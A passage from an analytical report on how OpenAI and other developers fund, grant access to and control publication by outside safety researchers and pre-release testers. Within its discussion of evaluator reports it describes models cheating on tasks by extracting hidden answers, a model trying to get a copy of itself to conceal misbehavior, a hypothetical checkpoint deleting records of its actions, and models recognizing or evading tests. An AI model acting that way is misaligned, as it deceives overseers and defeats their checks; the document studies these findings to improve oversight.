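There is good evidence that OpenAI accepts unflattering work, at least from people who use its public models. OpenAI writes in its sharing and publication policy that outsiders should be able to evaluate its products, especially to understand weaknesses and problems with safety or bias. It welcomes publications about its API and doesn't ask to see them first, but it asks researchers to report security flaws immediately and may act on papers about misuse to protect its users.

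*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* reports that none of the commercial programs publishes its rules on what researchers may publish. That seems too strong for OpenAI, which asks applicants to read this policy before they apply. The policy is old, and its sample wording for authors still refers to GPT-3, but the current application page links to it, so it probably still applies.

OpenAI gives up little with this policy, because anyone can buy access and publish a critical paper. The policy also doesn't require OpenAI's reviewers to fund critical proposals. Still, it is a public statement that a researcher could quote if the company objected to her paper, and it is much more generous than OpenAI's terms for pre-release testers, who need its written approval to publish. OpenAI chooses which researchers and topics to support with credits, but it leaves publication to the researcher.

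### OpenAI's Safety Fellowship

A fellowship can affect a researcher's choice of topic far more than credits can, because it pays living costs. OpenAI announced its Safety Fellowship on April 6, 2026, as a pilot for researchers outside the company, to run from September 14, 2026, to February 5, 2027. The priority areas are safety evaluation, ethics, robustness, scalable mitigations (safeguards that keep working as models and their use grow), safety methods that protect privacy, oversight of AI agents, and the most serious kinds of misuse. OpenAI adds "among others," so it may accept other topics. It expects each fellow to produce a substantial piece of work, such as a paper, a test or a dataset.

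Fellows get $3,850 a week and up to $15,000 a month for computing, according to Exame's *OpenAI lança programa de bolsas para engenheiros e pesquisadores* (2026). Over 21 weeks, the stipend comes to about $81,000 and computing could add more than $70,000, so one fellow may cost OpenAI as much as 150 research credits. Anthropic pays the same weekly stipend and provides about the same computing budget.

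OpenAI's staff have a lot of influence over this money. Shortlisted applicants take technical tests and interview with OpenAI researchers, who then mentor them. OpenAI calls the research independent, which is true in the sense that fellows come from outside the company. But in its announcement, OpenAI doesn't explain how fellows choose their projects or whether a mentor can reject one. Fellows have no access to OpenAI's internal systems, so they can study its public models closely but can't check what the company does before release.

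OpenAI's fellows can work from the offices of Constellation, Anthropic's recruiting partner, and questions about applications go to a Constellation address. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) describes Constellation as a nonprofit that supports AI safety research. It also runs its own five-month fellowship, Astra, with outside mentors, and reports that over 80% of the first cohort now work full-time in AI safety. Constellation was therefore a plausible candidate if OpenAI had wanted a broker to choose the fellows and approve their topics, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't say whether it considered this.

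The fellowship's timing made its reception awkward. OpenAI announced it at 12:12 PM, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026), hours after The New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz into the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They reported that OpenAI had dissolved two safety teams and no longer listed safety among its most significant activities in its tax filings. When they asked to interview researchers working on existential safety, a company representative replied that it wasn't "a thing." Farrow pointed out the timing on social media.

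He had reason to be suspicious. The Next Web lists three safety-related teams that OpenAI disbanded between May 2024 and February 2026. OpenAI had promised one of them, the superalignment team, a fifth of its computing power when the team started. Paying outsiders to work on safety could make the decisions to disband these teams look better, and it costs much less than a fifth of OpenAI's computing power.

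But the timing doesn't prove that OpenAI created the fellowship in response to the article. The company couldn't have arranged mentors, a budget, an application form and a partnership with Constellation in a few hours. It knew from the journalists' questions that an article was coming, though perhaps not on which day, so it might have brought an existing plan forward. The timing might also have been a coincidence. OpenAI could have picked the date weeks before, and companies that make frequent announcements will sometimes make one on the day of a bad story.

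Other motives would explain the fellowship equally well. OpenAI's stated aims are to support independent research and develop new talent, and the stipend, which matches Anthropic's, suggests that the two companies were competing for the same applicants. Messages showing when OpenAI decided on the program and its launch date would be much better evidence than the timing of the launch.

OpenAI planned to notify successful applicants by July 25. Three weeks after the September start date, no public list of the fellows or their projects seems to have appeared. The projects would show how broadly OpenAI interprets its priorities, especially whether it is paying anyone to study its own record.

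### Goodwill

Goodwill is the hardest of the benefits to measure because it takes several forms. A researcher may feel grateful, and she may avoid giving offense because she hopes for more support. She may thank the company in her paper, which associates its name with serious science. She also gets used to its products. After a year of free credits, her code and earlier results all involve one company's models, and paying for those is easier than starting again with a competitor's.

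Giving a researcher $1,000 in credits probably costs the developer less than $1,000, because that is the price the researcher would have paid, and the company only has to supply the computing.

OpenAI now pursues goodwill on a much bigger scale. In July 2026 it launched a program to give 100,000 academics free use of its most advanced models through 2027, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026). The program is starting with 10,000 people, and each researcher can invite four colleagues, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*. It is part of a commitment of more than $250 million to outside science.

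OpenAI says openly that participants' feedback will help it learn where its models are useful and where they fall short. In its announcement, it also names two prestigious institutions that already have access, the Institute for Advanced Study and the École normale supérieure, and mentions that more and more papers acknowledge ChatGPT's help. Outlook Business sees the offer as part of a strategy to embed OpenAI's technology in scientific research. That is an outsider's inference, but a reasonable one, since companies have long given free products to students and academics to win future customers.

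OpenAI needs very little control over research to run the program. It checks that applicants work at a research university and asks about their planned scientific use. It says its strategy is "not to decide which scientific problems deserve attention," and by default it doesn't train models on participants' data. So a developer can gain gratitude, publicity and loyal users from many researchers without choosing their topics. It could earn much of the same goodwill by giving credits to a broker, as long as recipients knew who had paid for them.

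A researcher who uses free credits to measure how often OpenAI's models give dangerous advice is judging the company that gave her the credits, and gratitude could affect her conclusions. A researcher who uses ChatGPT to study proteins doesn't have this conflict of interest, because she isn't judging OpenAI.

### What small gifts do to doctors

Medicine has the best evidence on whether small gifts affect professional judgment. *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research* explains the usual theory, reciprocity, which holds that people who receive a small gift feel indebted and return the favor. Drug companies in the US buy doctors many meals, and public records show which doctors accepted them, so researchers can compare the meals with the doctors' prescriptions.

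In *Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for medicare beneficiaries* (2016), DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues studied 279,669 doctors who treated patients on Medicare, the US health program mainly for older people. They chose four heavily promoted brand-name drugs, each with alternatives in the same class, and counted 63,524 payments linked to these drugs between August and December 2013. About 95% of the payments were meals, worth less than $20 on average.

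Doctors who accepted a single meal prescribed the promoted drug more often than doctors who accepted none. The table gives odds ratios, where 1 means no difference between the groups. The last column is a rough conversion that uses the drug's average share of prescriptions as the share among doctors who had no meal.

| Promoted drug | Average share of prescriptions in its class | Odds ratio with one meal | Implied share with one meal |
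|---|---|---|---|
| Rosuvastatin, for cholesterol | 8.8% | 1.18 | 10.2% |
| Nebivolol, a beta-blocker | 3.3% | 1.70 | 5.5% |
| Olmesartan, for blood pressure | 1.6% | 1.52 | 2.4% |
| Desvenlafaxine, an antidepressant | 0.6% | 2.18 | 1.3% |

The differences are large in relative terms for three of the drugs, but even doctors who accepted a meal mostly prescribed something else. Doctors who accepted more meals, or more expensive ones, prescribed the drugs at still higher rates. TCTMD's *When Industry Pays for Meals* reports that the pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for factors including each doctor's specialty, region, practice size and general preference for brand-name drugs.

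DeJong and colleagues state that they found an association, not cause and effect. Sales representatives may prefer to visit doctors who already like the drug, and those doctors may be happier to have lunch with them. The prescription data also cover all of 2013, while the meal data cover only its last five months, so some of the prescriptions came before the lunch that supposedly influenced them. Fortune (2016) reported that the drug industry's trade group claimed that the study's data were cherry-picked.

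Later research suggests that the meals do have some effect. Grennan, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch?*, studied changes in payments that came from the indirect effects of conflict-of-interest policies at academic medical centers rather than from a doctor's own preferences. Payments changed prescribing for the class of heart drugs they studied, by different amounts for different doctors, and companies targeted the doctors who responded most. A simple comparison like the one in 2016 therefore probably mixes the influence of the meals with the companies' skill at choosing which doctors to target. Another study found an average monthly increase of 4% in sales of the promoted drugs in the year after a marketing visit. A co-author told Dean (2020), in *After free lunch from drug firms, doctors increase prescriptions*, that this was well below some earlier estimates.

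These findings apply only loosely to AI researchers. A grant of $1,000 is worth at least 50 of those meals, but it pays for work rather than being a personal gift. Doctors also choose drugs in private, many times a week, while researchers publish their methods and invite others to check them. This openness should make it harder for gratitude to change a measured result, but it does less to prevent gentler wording or a decision not to run the most damaging test.

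Anthropic or OpenAI could use applications they already have to test whether credits lead researchers to write more favorably about the company. They could compare applicants who just qualified for credits with those who just missed out, since the two groups should otherwise be much alike. If those who got credits went on to write noticeably more favorable papers, the credits would be the most likely reason. Anthropic could start with its AI for Science applicants, whom it already ranks by score. Outsiders would need those scores and the names of the rejected applicants to run the same test.

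## OpenAI's contracts with pre-release testers and control over findings

OpenAI lets researchers who receive credits publish freely, but it reserves the right to approve what testers of unreleased models write. Outsiders can use the contract excerpts it has published to work out which findings it could hold back and for how long.

### Three kinds of outside assessment

OpenAI describes three ways outsiders assess its models. In one, independent evaluation, an outside team uses its own methods to judge what a model can do. For GPT-5, such teams studied how long the model could work without help, whether it would deceive its overseers, and how useful it was for planning lab work or cyberattacks.

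In a methodology review, outsiders check the company's experiments instead of running their own. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, it tested whether a malicious user could retrain them to be dangerous in biology or cybersecurity. It did the retraining itself because few organizations outside the big developers have the equipment and skills, and it asked assessors to criticize its methods and results over several weeks.

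In expert probing, specialists try the model on tasks from their own field and answer a survey. OpenAI gave biology experts a version of the model that refused no requests and asked them how much it would help someone like them compared with a novice.

Outsiders have the least control over the findings in expert probing, because OpenAI collects their answers and reports them in its system cards, which describe each model's abilities and risks. In a methodology review, OpenAI chooses the experiments, but the assessors make recommendations that readers can compare with what it then did. For gpt-oss, OpenAI recorded which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others. One of the reviewers, the nonprofit evaluator METR, published its own summary on October 23, 2025. Independent evaluators draw their own conclusions, so they have the most to lose from a publication clause.

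OpenAI has some influence over independent evaluators' methods too. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks anyone who measures the capabilities of OpenAI's models to run at least a baseline through Codex, the company's own coding agent. OpenAI's reason is sound, because a poor setup can make a model look weaker than it is. But Codex can also give the lower result. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, in November 2025, it estimated that the model could complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours and 42 minutes. With Codex, METR's preliminary estimate was under an hour. OpenAI asks for Codex only as a minimum, so testers can still add their own setups.

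### From a test to a public page

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max includes a dated log that helps show how a finding reaches the public. METR got an early checkpoint on November 4. The next day it got access to the model's reasoning and sent OpenAI questions about how the company had trained and used the model. It received a second checkpoint on November 7 and answers to its most important questions on November 10. On November 11, OpenAI told METR that the second checkpoint was final. On November 12, OpenAI said that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally run its tests again. METR sent OpenAI a draft on November 14.

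OpenAI's communications and legal staff then had to approve the text. METR had studied two dangers, AI greatly speeding up AI research and AI surviving on its own outside human control, and concluded that the model posed little risk of either.

Part of METR's argument depends on information that readers can't see. METR assumed that over the next six months, even on an aggressive forecast, OpenAI's models wouldn't become able to complete half of all 20-hour tasks. OpenAI gave it confidential information about the assumptions behind this limit, and METR says the limit is justified but doesn't say why. Readers have to trust METR on this, and METR had to trust OpenAI because it didn't independently verify what the company told it.

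Findings can also appear in OpenAI's system card. According to OpenAI's answers to the Future of Life Institute, the card may contain excerpts from the tester's report that both sides agree on, or OpenAI's own summary, which the tester can check for factual errors. OpenAI has the final say over the card, and the tester's own report also requires OpenAI's approval.

### What the contracts cover

The excerpts, which OpenAI calls "illustrative," come from at least two kinds of agreement. In some passages the tester is a "Supplier," who performs services for OpenAI, and in others a "Researcher," who has more freedom to publish.

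Suppliers may use their work for research and academic publication if the use isn't commercial and doesn't reveal OpenAI's confidential information without written permission. They must also submit the text to OpenAI for "review and approval in writing" before they publish or disclose anything.

The last condition gives OpenAI more than confidentiality requires, since the supplier has already promised not to reveal secrets. A tester may not know what counts as a secret, so OpenAI has a reasonable case for reading drafts. But it needs the power to approve them only when the two sides disagree, because a tester would normally remove a secret once OpenAI pointed it out.

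OpenAI also defines confidential information broadly. In one excerpt, the definition covers the work product of the supplier (here, the tester), the terms of the agreement, and anything the supplier learns about the company's business, products or technology. A tester's report is therefore confidential as soon as she writes it, even if it contains no secrets, and she can't tell her readers the terms she agreed to unless OpenAI consents. There are exceptions for information that is already public, that she already had, or that she properly got from someone else.

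Another excerpt makes "Non-Public Models" confidential, along with everything they produce and any work the supplier creates by using them. Whether a model counts as non-public depends on its status on the date when the supplier proposes to publish, not the date of the test. If a supplier tests a model in March, OpenAI releases that version in April, and the supplier proposes to publish in May, the model is no longer non-public. But the definition includes every version and snapshot, so a checkpoint that OpenAI never releases stays non-public indefinitely, even after its successor is released.

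The terms for researchers are looser. Researchers don't need approval to publish results from versions that OpenAI has made generally available. Results from other versions need written approval, but the duty of confidentiality ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets. The supplier excerpts contain no such time limit.

### A fault in a checkpoint that nobody releases

Suppose a tester gives a checkpoint 200 tasks in early March and finds that it deletes the record of its own actions in 12 of them. She tells OpenAI, which trains the model further. In late March she tests the final version, which deletes the record in one of 200 tasks. OpenAI releases that version on April 1.

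| Finding | Before April 1 | After April 1, supplier terms | After April 1, researcher terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint deleted records in 12 of 200 tasks | Needs approval | Needs approval, with no time limit in the excerpts | Needs approval for two years, then free unless a trade secret |
| The final version did so in 1 of 200, in her March test | Needs approval | Still needs approval | Free |
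| The rate fell from 6% to 0.5% | Needs approval | Needs approval | Needs approval for two years, because it includes the checkpoint result |
| Results of a new test on the public model, outside the contract | Not yet possible | Free | Free |

This is a literal reading of the excerpts, and a full contract might contain other terms. In the last row, the tester is in the same position as any customer.

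After the launch, she can warn the public about the remaining fault, but she will find it harder to publish that an earlier version had it twelve times as often.

This finding matters even though the public never used the checkpoint, because readers need both numbers to ask why the rate fell from 6% to 0.5%. The extra training may have fixed the behavior, or the model may have learned to behave well when it detects a test. METR (2026) raises the second possibility in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model. METR writes that it could become more worried if future models show far fewer undesirable tendencies, since they may have learned to evade detection.

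### What companies told the Future of Life Institute

The best comparison of OpenAI's terms with those of other developers comes from the survey that the Future of Life Institute sends to companies for its AI Safety Index. The 2026 version has 34 questions, mostly multiple choice, and six concern outside testing before release. Companies can skip any question and add comments. The institute tells them not to include confidential information, because it plans to publish every answer in full.

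Answering is voluntary. By July 2025, three of the seven companies listed in the institute's announcement had replied (Hardin, 2025). *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* reports that five of eight companies took part that December (Cumming, 2025). In 2026, five of nine took part.

The table shows what each company reported about publication.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
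|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Approval for pre-release results; free publication of independent tests on the released model | Same | Same; some findings stay internal |
| Google DeepMind | No reply | Publishes its own summary | Same |
| Anthropic | No reply | Testers may publish after review and possible redaction; Anthropic also publishes a summary | Same |
| Z.ai (earlier Zhipu AI) | Several arrangements, including free publication | Free publication after release | No outside testing |
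| xAI | No outside testing | Testers may publish after review and possible redaction | No reply |
| Meta | No reply | No reply | Replied, but gave no answer on publication |

OpenAI attracts most of the attention because it has published its contract language, but Google DeepMind's terms look stricter. The survey let companies select every arrangement that applied, and Google DeepMind selected only the one in which it publishes its own summary of the evaluators' key findings. It adds that it publishes these summaries at a "high level" and has the final say over its model cards, its equivalent of system cards. That answer implies that outsiders who test a Google model before release cannot publish their results themselves, whereas OpenAI's testers can ask to.

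OpenAI added in 2026 that some findings stay internal because the evaluators prefer it, and gave some testing by the US and UK governments as an example.

Another survey question covers the longest period of continuous access that any outside tester had before release. OpenAI chose "more than two weeks" in both 2025 surveys. In December 2025, Google DeepMind and Z.ai chose more than three weeks and xAI more than five, while Anthropic seems to have left the question blank. These are the longest periods, so other testers may have had much less time. A short testing period also limits publication, because testers can't report faults they had no time to find. Google DeepMind partly addresses this by letting testers give interim findings before launch and continue testing afterwards.

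All these answers are self-reported, and the institute can't see the contracts. Companies have a reason to present themselves well, because the expert panel that grades them uses the answers as evidence. In July 2025, for example, Zhipu AI selected the answer that it had commissioned outside tests, then explained that it intended to share its model with organizations it preferred not to name. It isn't clear from this that any test had taken place.

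The 2026 document also has small errors. The institute put an answer about Google's Gemini models in OpenAI's column, on a question unrelated to publication, and still lists OpenAI's model as GPT-5, though OpenAI's reply concerns GPT-5.5. OpenAI's answers about publication match its contract excerpts, so they are probably reliable. The other companies' answers are harder to check.

### What the testers say about review

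OpenAI's best evidence that it doesn't misuse its approval right is a statement in METR's report on GPT-5, which OpenAI quotes in its survey answers: "We did not make changes to conclusions, takeaways or tone." METR added that it hadn't made any other changes it considered problematic.

Lucas Sato, a METR employee, later told a reader what METR had removed from its GPT-5 report: details and specific wording from its list of questions to OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had shared with the company on August 1. He repeated that none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone. His list is more useful than a general assurance because readers can see what kind of material is missing and judge whether it is likely to matter.

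METR has repeated but qualified its statement in later reports. In its June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR describes an "informal understanding" that OpenAI would check for confidential material and wouldn't judge METR's conclusions about safety. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore tells readers not to treat its evaluation as robust formal oversight.

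METR also writes that it can freely publish the parts of its evaluation that depend only on information that is now public. This permission seems closer to the researcher terms than to the supplier terms, though METR says only that it signed a standard non-disclosure agreement.

An informal understanding has some value between people who expect to keep working together, but less if those people leave or a finding threatens an important release. OpenAI's communications staff also had to approve the post, which is a little awkward because checking for trade secrets would normally be a job for lawyers or engineers. The communications staff may only coordinate announcements, but they are also the people most likely to care how a report sounds.

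METR's reports since then suggest that OpenAI does let testers publish unfavorable findings. METR reported that it had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The cheating was so common that METR couldn't produce a reliable measurement. The model could complete half of the tasks that take a person about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, or more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR also mentioned incidents, disclosed to it by OpenAI, in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior.

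Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, also published an awkward result. It warned GPT-5.5, in effect, that high scores might lead OpenAI to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples with this warning, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model recognized a test of its alignment. It found none in the control samples. OpenAI describes this result in its playbook and cautions against reading too much into the good score.

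OpenAI approved these reports, so it doesn't try to suppress every embarrassing finding. However, METR also concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol didn't reach OpenAI's highest risk level for AI self-improvement, and it called OpenAI's ability to detect misbehavior reassuring. Nobody outside OpenAI seems to know how the company would respond to a draft that concluded a model was too dangerous to release.

METR argues that accepting these terms gives it access it wouldn't otherwise have. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided a version without safeguards, the model's unedited reasoning, and information about incidents inside the company, none of which an outsider with an ordinary account would get. METR thinks companies should be able to share technical details without having them published, and it prefers to try out this kind of evaluation without the "additional friction" of a formal oversight relationship.

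This is a good argument for confidentiality and for letting OpenAI read drafts. It is a weaker argument for letting OpenAI approve conclusions, unless the company would refuse access on any other terms. OpenAI hasn't said whether it would. Anthropic tried a different arrangement in October 2025, when METR reviewed the company's report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work. Anthropic wrote the report mostly from information it planned to publish. METR read the full text, including the parts Anthropic intended to cut, and could therefore judge whether the cuts mattered.

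Money might also make a tester more willing to accept changes. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and says that payment never depends on the results. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies give it free access and tokens. In its 2026 survey reply, OpenAI lists METR and the US and UK government testers as having no financial ties to it. It lists Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio as having no governance ties, but does not include them among the testers with no financial ties. A tester that depends on OpenAI for its next contract has a conflict of interest when OpenAI asks for a change, even if the request is reasonable.

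METR can also avoid the problem by testing some models without help from their developers, as it did with DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025. Nobody had to approve its reports on them, but METR had no inside information about the models.

### What readers can infer from a clean report

An approval right makes good news less convincing, even if the developer never blocks a report. Suppose outsiders test 100 models, of which 20 have a serious fault. They find the fault in 16 of the 20, miss it in the other 4, and never report a fault that isn't there. For each model, the developer then publishes a document that includes only the findings it has approved.

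If the company approves everything, readers see 16 damaging results and 84 clean ones. Four of the 84 clean-looking models have a fault:

4 ÷ 84 ≈ 4.8%

Now suppose it blocks a quarter of the damaging results, which is 4 of the 16. Readers see 12 damaging results and 88 clean ones, and the clean group contains the 4 faults that the testers missed as well as the 4 that the company hid:

(4 + 4) ÷ 88 ≈ 9.1%

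| Share of damaging findings blocked | Models that look clean | Faulty models among them | Chance that a clean-looking model is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 4 | 4.8% |
| A quarter | 88 | 8 | 9.1% |
| Half | 92 | 12 | 13.0% |
| All | 100 | 20 | 20.0% |

In the bottom row, a clean document tells readers nothing, because the risk is the same 20% as before anyone ran a test.

Readers don't know which row describes the company. Because it has the right to block findings, readers who suspect it would block a quarter of the damaging ones should put the risk at about 9%, even if it has never blocked any and the true figure is 4.8%.

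Damaging reports don't lose credibility in the same way. In this example, every model with a damaging report is faulty, whatever the company does with the other reports. So the approval right mainly weakens the credibility of the findings OpenAI would most like people to believe, which gives the company a selfish reason to narrow that right.

METR's statements and the unflattering results that OpenAI has approved should both move readers toward the top row. But METR can only make such a statement in a published report, so it couldn't use a blocked report to tell readers about the block. Testers may also soften a draft before sending it because they expect objections. This affects readers just as a blocked finding does, and even the reviewers wouldn't know it had happened.

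OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by publishing how many drafts it reviews each year, how many it asks testers to change, and how many it refuses. It could also let testers announce each evaluation when it begins, so that readers would notice if a report never appeared. Neither step would reveal anything about how OpenAI builds its models.

### Good and bad reasons for delay

OpenAI has legitimate reasons to delay some findings, including security. If a tester finds a way around a model's safeguards, publishing the exact prompts could help criminals before the company has fixed the problem. But it is usually possible to report a weakness without giving away the method. For example, the UK AI Security Institute found a single attack that got GPT-5.5 to produce forbidden cybersecurity content for every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. In its playbook, OpenAI explains roughly how the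 attack worked but doesn't print the prompts.

Protecting trade secrets is also a good reason for confidentiality. A competitor could profit if a tester revealed how OpenAI trained a model or when it plans to finish the next one. This reason is much weaker for information about how a model behaves. Long transcripts might help a competitor copy the model or guess its abilities before launch, but a competitor would learn very little from the fact that a checkpoint deleted its records in 12 tasks out of 200. Yet the contracts treat everything that an unreleased model produces as confidential, so they cover its behavior as well.

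Factual errors justify some delay too. The bug that OpenAI reported to METR in November 2025 could have made the results wrong, and METR was right to take it seriously. A company often knows things about its systems that a tester doesn't. If the two still disagree after the tester has checked, the tester can publish the result alongside the company's objection, so the company doesn't need a veto to correct a mistake.

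Tone is a bad reason for a company to change a tester's report. A company that finds a report harsh can easily reply through its website or press office. Tone is also hard to separate from substance. If a tester changes "the safeguards failed" to "the safeguards could be improved," every number in her report stays the same, but a hurried reader comes away with a different conclusion. METR says that OpenAI's review didn't change the tone of its report, though the terms in the contract excerpts wouldn't have prevented such a change.

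Before a launch, almost any report would reveal an unannounced product, and companies are entitled to keep their plans private for a while. That reason no longer applies once the model is out, and a company that delays a damaging report for another month is protecting its sales. But delay before launch can also do more harm, because a warning could still prevent the release. Such a delay would be easier to accept if the tester could take a serious warning to a regulator. The researcher excerpt permits disclosures that a law or court order requires, but contains no exception for a voluntary warning.

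OpenAI has suggested that a good evaluation report should include the claim that the test supports, the tasks, the model version, the budget and the checks for misleading results, where security and confidentiality allow. Its list doesn't include who approved the text, what they removed or why. METR already gives some of this information in its notes on independence, and OpenAI could ask every tester to add such a note.

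A contract can also delay disclosure of a company's ties to an evaluator. Epoch AI, a research institute, announced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had funded it. Epoch disclosed the funding that December, around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model's results on the problems. Epoch later explained that its agreement had prevented it from revealing the partnership earlier, and admitted that it should have negotiated harder for openness. By the time of the disclosure, mathematicians had written problems for the set without knowing who was paying. Some of them might have refused to take part had they known, though the funding may not have affected the quality of the problems.

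## OpenAI's early and trusted access programs and the records they produce

OpenAI can learn about a tester's findings long before she sends it a draft, because every question she asks a closed model and every answer she gets pass through the developer's servers. OpenAI has offered outsiders several kinds of early or less restricted access, and its public terms describe what it may do with the records.

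### What a developer can see

By default, OpenAI logs API prompts and answers to check for abuse. It keeps the logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to protect its services or other people. It also collects usage statistics, billing details and other data that don't include the text of prompts or answers. Some tools keep more. OpenAI's own tool for running evaluations, for example, keeps a researcher's data until she deletes them.

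Suppose a researcher has 400 unpublished questions that test whether a model lies about its mistakes. If she asks each question 25 times, she sends 10,000 requests, and OpenAI's log then contains her whole test, all the answers, and the time and size of each request. OpenAI can't see her notes, her draft or her results from competitors' models. But many researchers use a second model to grade the answers, and if hers is also from OpenAI, the log includes her scoring instructions and the scores, so someone who read it could work out her main result before she did.

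Paying customers leave the same records, but the in-house program also collects an application in which the researcher gives her name, institution and research question. OpenAI might otherwise notice 10,000 odd questions about mistakes and have no idea what they were for. From the application, it can learn who is asking and why, and guess when to expect a paper. A broker could keep the application to itself and give the researcher a numbered account, so that the developer had the log but not her name or purpose.

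### The early access terms of December 2024

In December 2024, OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply for access to its next models before release, including o3-mini, a model that reasons before it answers. *Early access for safety testing* suggested that researchers build new tests of dangerous abilities, or controlled demonstrations of serious harm the models could cause without further safeguards. OpenAI preferred demonstrations that weren't possible with widely used models. Applications closed on January 10, 2025.

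Both kinds of project would be valuable to a developer, because a good test can take months to write and a demonstration shows exactly how a model fails at its worst.

OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024) fit on one page. Researchers could use the models only for safety research and couldn't share their access. OpenAI could withdraw any feature without notice. It could also review prompts and completions (the model's answers) "to enforce these terms."

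Enforcement is a narrow purpose that doesn't obviously cover reading a researcher's prompts to plan a product or prepare a reply to her paper. But OpenAI didn't promise to tell researchers when it reviewed their prompts, and it didn't give any outsider the power to check why, so researchers had to trust it to respect that limit.

Feedback was optional, but OpenAI could use any it received "without restriction." The terms don't define feedback. A researcher who told OpenAI that the model lies more often when the user sounds angry would share one finding. If she attached 50 of her 400 questions as examples, she might also be giving the company permission to train on them. She could describe the fault without sharing the questions, but the fault would then be harder to fix.

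The terms also prohibited using the answers to train another model. This stops competitors from copying o3-mini cheaply but, read literally, it would also stop researchers from doing ordinary safety work, such as training a small lie detector on the model's answers.

### Trusted access for biology

OpenAI's trusted access programs are mainly for biologists who want to use a model, not for researchers who want to evaluate it. Its standard safeguards hinder some legitimate biology because the same knowledge can help make a vaccine or a weapon. OpenAI therefore places fewer restrictions on organizations it has vetted.

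The programs differ in who can apply. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions that already have a service agreement with the company, so an independent critic without one cannot apply. Institutions request an application from their OpenAI account representative, and OpenAI reviews their biosafety, security and intended use. Approved institutions get more detailed answers from the model on sensitive topics, though not on weapons, and OpenAI continues to monitor for abuse.

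The other program is open to any organization that fills in a web form, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, and passes the checks. The conditions are much stricter than those for early access. The organization needs controls against misuse by its own staff and a named person to oversee access. It must report suspected misuse, unauthorized access or any breach of the terms to OpenAI within 24 hours. It may use the program only for the activities in its approved application and must tell OpenAI about any important change to the information in that application, so OpenAI learns about changes in research plans as well as security problems.

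OpenAI may also take any action it considers necessary, "in its sole discretion," to protect its services "or its business." It can end access without a refund, ask for more documents or add new conditions. It can change the terms by posting a new version, which an organization accepts by continuing to use the program.

Most of these conditions are reasonable for a tool that could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. If someone steals a password, even 24 hours is a long time. But the clause protecting OpenAI's business goes further than biosecurity requires, because a critical paper could also hurt the business. There is no sign that OpenAI has used the clause against such a paper.

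The clause would matter most to a biosecurity group measuring how much the model would help an attacker. Such a group could qualify, because OpenAI includes biosecurity among the approved uses. OpenAI would then have the plan and logs of a group evaluating its model, and could end the project at any time.

### What the records are good for

There is good evidence for some uses of researchers' records, but others are only possible.

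| Use | Documented | Merely possible |
|---|---|---|
| Catching misuse | OpenAI keeps logs for this, and its staff review flagged activity | |
| Repairing faults | Developers use what testers choose to report | Staff search researchers' logs for faults |
| Learning of critical work early | | Staff recognize a critic's test in the logs |
| Training on a test's questions | OpenAI may use early access feedback freely; Anthropic may train on data from its science credits | A developer trains on logged questions despite promising not to |
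| Product planning | OpenAI collects usage statistics and says academics' feedback helps it learn where its models fall short | Staff read researchers' prompts for ideas |

Developers can fix faults without reading anyone's logs when outside evaluators report what they find. OpenAI worked with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to explore how such evaluators could help it find and fix security faults in products such as ChatGPT Agent.

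Training on a test's questions would do the most damage to research. Say the model answers 40% of the researcher's 400 questions honestly, which is 160. A hundred of the questions then get into the training data, and the next model answers 95 of those honestly but is no better on the other 300:

(300 × 0.4) + 95 = 215, and 215 ÷ 400 ≈ 54%

The score rises by 14 points, although the model has learned only to pass part of the test. This could happen by accident, for instance if someone added the wrong folder to the training data.

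OpenAI says it hasn't trained on API data since March 2023 unless the customer opted in. The promise is clear, and OpenAI would lose a lot of business by breaking it. Researchers can also check for leaks themselves by asking only half of their questions now and saving the rest for the next model. A much better score by that model on the half already asked than on the saved half would suggest that the questions had leaked.

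Nothing OpenAI or Anthropic has published suggests that either company uses logs to get early warning of critical work, though such warning would be useful to a press office. Before a model's release, the logs would give OpenAI only a few weeks' extra notice, since testers need its approval for their drafts anyway. OpenAI would learn more from the logs of researchers using public models, who don't have to show it their drafts.

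### The terms for researchers on free credits

OpenAI's page on API data use makes no exception for free credits, so recipients presumably get the standard terms, under which OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days and doesn't train on the data unless they opt in. They can ask for zero data retention, but OpenAI has to approve it and sends inquiries to its sales team, which may not prioritize a student with $1,000 of free credit.

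The terms of Anthropic's science credits let it train on recipients' data. The terms of its safety credits apparently do not, presumably because those credits fall under its ordinary commercial terms. A researcher who studies Claude's faults would therefore do better to apply for safety credits, even if her project also counts as science.

### Logging before release

In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies whether they log what outside testers do before a release and keep those logs. Its published table shows answers from only two of the five companies that took part.

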